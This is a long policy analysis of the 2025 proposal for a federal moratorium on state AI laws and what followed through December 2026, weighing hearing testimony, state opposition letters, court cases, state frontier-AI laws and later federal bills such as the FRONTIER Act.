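Her view of the incentives is more convincing. A company that faces many state laws has a reason to want a single federal one. If Congress suspends those state laws for ten years, the company can do without a federal law for most of that time. Consumer groups and Democrats would want one more urgently, but they would have less to bargain with. If Obernolte wanted the moratorium to last months, he could have supported a shorter one. Passing a federal law before blocking state ones, as the Democrats wanted, also carried a risk, because Congress had no AI bill close to passage and state laws could keep multiplying in the meantime.

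A federal law would not have ended the disagreement over state rules. Kak described the state measures as "the floor, not the ceiling" and wanted a federal floor for data privacy. Bhargava wanted a single framework, which a federal law would not have provided if it let states add stricter rules.

Both sides cited the December 2024 report of the House AI Task Force, a bipartisan group of 24 members that Obernolte had chaired. Thierer offered the 273-page report, with its 85 recommendations, as evidence that Congress could lead on AI policy. Pallone replied that it contained "broad-stroke concepts" and no worked-out legislation. He said that in the chapter on preemption, the task force had found both benefits and drawbacks, recommended a study, and advised Congress to be precise about definitions and scope if it overrode state laws.

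Pallone described the chapter fairly. It presented preemption as a tool Congress could use in several ways, including by setting a minimum standard that states could exceed, and it recommended studying the AI rules that already applied in each sector. Obernolte could therefore support some form of preemption without contradicting his own report. The report is harder to reconcile with a moratorium that came before the study and whose definitions covered ordinary credit scores.

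Pallone also asked who would enforce any federal AI law. He said the Trump administration was firing technical experts and stripping independent commissions of their "bipartisan legitimacy". Clarke cited what she called the illegal attempt to fire the Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. President Trump had dismissed both in March 2025, leaving only Republicans on the commission.

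Kak praised the FTC's cases against Amazon, for keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant, and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers. The agency brought both under laws that were not written for AI, so the cases support Thierer's claim that existing law can reach AI harms. But such laws protect people only if an agency is willing and able to enforce them. The federal law that Democrats wanted to pass first would also achieve little if nobody enforced it. One solution would be to let state attorneys general enforce it, as they already can with the federal law on children's online privacy.

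### The letters from the states

Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress on 16 May to oppose the moratorium. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Oppose Efforts Prohibiting* (2025) lists signers from 37 states, the District of Columbia and two territories. About 15 of the signers were Republicans, including those from Ohio, Tennessee and South Carolina.

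The attorneys general of Colorado and Massachusetts both signed, although Governor Polis of Colorado supported the moratorium. At the hearing, Thierer quoted the Massachusetts attorney general as saying that existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws apply to AI. An official can believe that and still want the power to enforce newer laws.

The Illinois office overstated the danger when it claimed the ban would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level". Kelley Drye thought the provision was not meant to affect neutral laws such as those on deceptive practices, which are among an attorney general's main tools.

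State legislators objected too. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2025) counted about 550 AI bills in at least 45 states that session, roughly half of Obernolte's total. In its letter to the committee, the group argued that "legislative flexibility is essential" in a field that keeps changing.

In June, after the House had passed the bill, 260 legislators from all 50 states signed a letter asking Congress to remove the moratorium. They were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. The lead signers were Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* quotes the letter's objection that the ban would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states".

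The country has more than 7,000 state legislators, so 260 signatures cannot show what most of them thought. State officials also have an interest in keeping their powers. But the signers' even split between the parties makes it hard to describe opposition to the moratorium as a Democratic cause, regardless of how the parties divided at the hearing.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban after state officials of both parties opposed it, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). When supporters tried again in November 2025, 36 attorneys general signed a new letter, published by their national association (NAAG, 2025). In June 2026, 203 legislators opposed a later preemption bill. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans and counted the bill as the fourth such attempt in just over a year, according to Senator Mike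 Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*.

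## Where the two sides part, and the evidence on each point

### Are generally applicable laws enough?

The state officials who signed those letters wanted to keep laws written specifically for AI. Thierer and Heather thought such laws were mostly unnecessary because consumer protection, civil rights and product rules already cover harm done with AI. Kak thought those rules help too late, after someone has been hurt.

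Thierer quoted a 2023 statement in which Biden administration regulators said they could enforce their existing laws against automated systems. But their statement does not show that courts will agree, and the lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III is a better test.

In April 2023, Setzer downloaded Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters, according to Legal Newsline. He died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. According to the Reuters article *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026), she alleged that he killed himself shortly after a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character encouraged him to. Kak told the subcommittee as fact that the chatbot had lured him to suicide, but no court decided whether it had.

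The suit rested on product liability and negligence, according to *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's. Garcia also relied on Florida's law against deceptive trade practices. None of this law was written for AI. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech.

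Conway ruled on 21 May 2025, the day of the hearing, and let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She accepted that the app could be a product under product liability law, as long as the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

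The case never reached a jury because Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had sued because of its ties to the start-up, agreed to settle on 7 January 2026. Conway dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the companies also settled suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court documents did not disclose the terms.

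Conway's ruling is good evidence for Thierer's position. Garcia sued under ordinary law that the moratorium would probably not have blocked, and her case got far enough that two companies settled. But because they settled, no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, and other companies did not learn what precautions the law requires. The settlement also came almost two years after Setzer's death.

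Kak's argument was about prevention, so it matters whether the fear of being sued makes companies more careful. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while the lawsuits were pending. The lawsuits, brought under general law, may have prompted this, but the FTC had also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and California had enacted SB 243 in October. That law requires companion chatbots to remind minors that they are not human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Outsiders cannot tell which of these pressures mattered most.

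Veasey saw the New Orleans case as a reason for clear federal rules on police use of AI, while Heather saw it as a failure of enforcement. The case is harder for Heather's argument than he suggested. According to the *Washington Post* article that Veasey put in the record, a private camera network scanned faces on the street and alerted officers when it found a match. The city's 2022 ordinance allowed facial recognition only in narrower circumstances, such as a search for a particular suspect in a violent crime.

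Heather had a point, since a second rule might have worked no better than the first. But without the ordinance, which the city wrote specifically for this technology, the police would have had no such limit to break, and it is far from clear that scanning faces in a public street violates any general law. So the case shows that AI-specific rules need enforcement, not that people can do without them.

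The next few years should give better evidence. Thierer's position will look stronger if companies protect children as well in states that rely on lawsuits as they do in California, though the comparison will be imperfect because a company may change its product everywhere to satisfy one state. An appeals court could also hold that chatbot output is protected speech, which would make many lawsuits under general law harder to win and some state AI laws harder to defend.

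### Do state laws slow American firms and help China?

Bhargava and Thierer argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold back American companies, especially start-ups, while China caught up. Kak answered that the state laws were targeted, and Mullin called the choice between innovation and safeguards false.

Bhargava's estimate of 85 to 90% is hard to update because he did not say which tests he meant. Heather gave other measures of the American lead. He said that private AI investment in the United States in 2024 was 12 times China's, and that the United States had produced 40 state-of-the-art foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products are built), compared with China's 15.

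In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models are still American. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they are some months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led that group in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A lag in months cannot be converted into Bhargava's percentages, so it does not show whether the gap has grown or shrunk since the hearing.

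American officials think the US lead over China in AI has shrunk, but they don't blame the states. One told Reuters that Washington sees distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). If distillation is the main reason, overriding state laws would do little to address it.

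States now have some of the laws that supporters of the moratorium feared, though in a slightly different form. The first three laws below apply to developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
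| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Colorado AI Act | Replaced before it took effect | See below |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the dates and duties for California and New York, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers Illinois's audits. The New York law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Frazier and Thierer worried that several states would each demand their own audit, but so far only Illinois has. The reporting deadlines differ, but a company can meet both by reporting within 72 hours everywhere. This is a nuisance for a large developer but would not affect the two garage innovators in Obernolte's example.

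Colorado's original act would have been the better test of the burden on ordinary businesses, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law, due to take effect in January 2027, that focuses mainly on telling people about automated decisions. Supporters of a moratorium can point out that legislators evidently came to agree with critics that the original act was too burdensome. Opponents can reply that the state fixed it without a federal ban.

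It also means nobody will ever measure what the original act cost. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what any of these laws costs a company, either by the time of the hearing or since, and the European estimates cover different duties.

Without cost data, the industry's growth doesn't prove Kak right. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and California's SB 53 had been in force all year. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which several had already done voluntarily, and the other laws had not taken effect. Investment and demand have also grown so much that they could hide a real cost. Anthropic might have grown faster without the law, and its growth doesn't show whether legal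 bills led any start-ups to give up.

Poor financial results would prove just as little about the effect of state laws. Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter and it made an operating loss, but the company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. A supporter of the moratorium who blamed state law would need to separate its effect from that of the contracts.

More useful evidence would include what companies spend on lawyers, audits and paperwork for each state, and which products they delayed or withheld there. Researchers could collect such evidence from January by comparing small companies covered by Colorado's new law with similar companies in neighbouring states. To connect the results to China, they would then have to show that the cost delayed American models by a meaningful part of their lead over Chinese ones.

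### Why the privacy bills failed

Obernolte expected the moratorium to speed up a federal law, and Trahan expected it to delay one. Both cited Congress's failure to pass a national privacy law as evidence.

Obernolte blamed the states, which he said felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks". Trahan blamed the industry and Republican leaders. She said the Speaker and the majority leader killed a bipartisan bill as soon as Big Tech started to lobby against it. Soto also blamed Republican leaders, and Bilirakis reminded him that "it goes both ways", because Democratic leaders had blocked an earlier bill.

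They were describing two different failures. In July 2022 the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker, objected that it did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had under state law, and she did not bring it to the floor. This fits Obernolte's account well. In June 2024 the committee was about to vote on a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, when Republicans cancelled the session. House Republican leaders had opposed the bill, as Trahan said, but civil rights groups had also turned against it after its drafters removed protections against discrimination.

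An existing state law helped to stop a federal one in 2022, and a moratorium on state privacy laws might have removed that obstacle. But it would not have removed the opposition from the industry or Republican leaders in 2024, and it might have made delay easier for them.

### From the House vote to the executive order

The House passed the budget bill that contained the moratorium by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said in June that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Her admission gives some support to Castor's complaint that Republicans had slipped the ban in unnoticed.

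In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a funding condition, which was easier to defend as a budget measure. States that wanted federal broadband money could not enforce their AI laws for ten years. He later limited the condition to a new $500 million fund. On 29 June he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to cut the period to five years. They also agreed to spare some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

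Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She said Congress could not block the states until it had passed federal protections, such as a children's online safety law and a privacy law. Schrier had told Republicans almost exactly the same thing at the hearing. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, but left it out. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them, and he asked for a proposal for a federal law that would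 override state ones.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with an existing federal statute. The order therefore put pressure on the states but did not stop them from enforcing their AI laws, which the moratorium would have done.

### Obernolte and Trahan's draft

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft law, the Great American AI Act, for comment before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Roll Call (2026) reported that two Republicans and two Democrats joined them.

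For three years, the draft would block state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Insurance Journal (2026) explained that states could not require a company to test a model before releasing it, but could still regulate how people and businesses use AI.

The draft is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which covered almost every kind of AI system and automated decision. Under the draft, a state could still require chatbots to identify themselves, make campaigns label deepfakes or restrict an insurer's use of software to deny care. It is less clear whether Colorado could have kept its old requirement that developers document their systems. The draft would mostly affect laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, which regulate the companies that build the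 most advanced models.

Unlike the moratorium, the draft would also put federal duties on those companies. They would have to publish safety information, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and use independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Companies that breached key obligations could face civil penalties, according to *US Federal* by Samp, Tobey and colleagues.

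Technology firms praised the limit on state laws, but the draft as a whole drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times. The shorter period did not win over the 203 state legislators who objected to preemption that month. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

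The sponsors responded on 23 July by introducing a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires the very largest developers to hire licensed outside auditors, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' incident reports. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had backed the June draft, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving it, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

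The new bill would stop states from adding duties on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still enforce general laws, according to PRIA, a site that summarises legislation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the preemption would start immediately, while the system of outside auditors would take years to build. The group also warned that loose drafting might block laws that protect patients and consumers. The bill covers far less than the 2025 moratorium, but its preemption has no end date, so it could block some state laws for much longer.

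Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards, CBS News reported that month in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. As of early December, neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act is law. If both chambers do not pass the FRONTIER Act before this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Members of the next Congress seem more eager to regulate, but President Trump could veto a bill he finds too strict, as Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

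These events fit Trahan's account better than Obernolte's. Congress left the states free to act, several of them regulated the largest developers, and within about a year the two members had written a federal proposal together. The June draft came shortly after Illinois legislators passed their bill. But Congress was also under pressure from rapid advances in AI and from the White House, which was asking for a federal law. Nobody can know what Congress would have done if the moratorium had passed.

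If Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act while state laws are still in force, that will show that it did not need to stop the states first. If the effort fails again because states oppose it to defend their own laws, that would support Obernolte. A veto, or party leaders refusing to hold a vote under industry pressure, would instead point to obstacles that a moratorium would not have removed.
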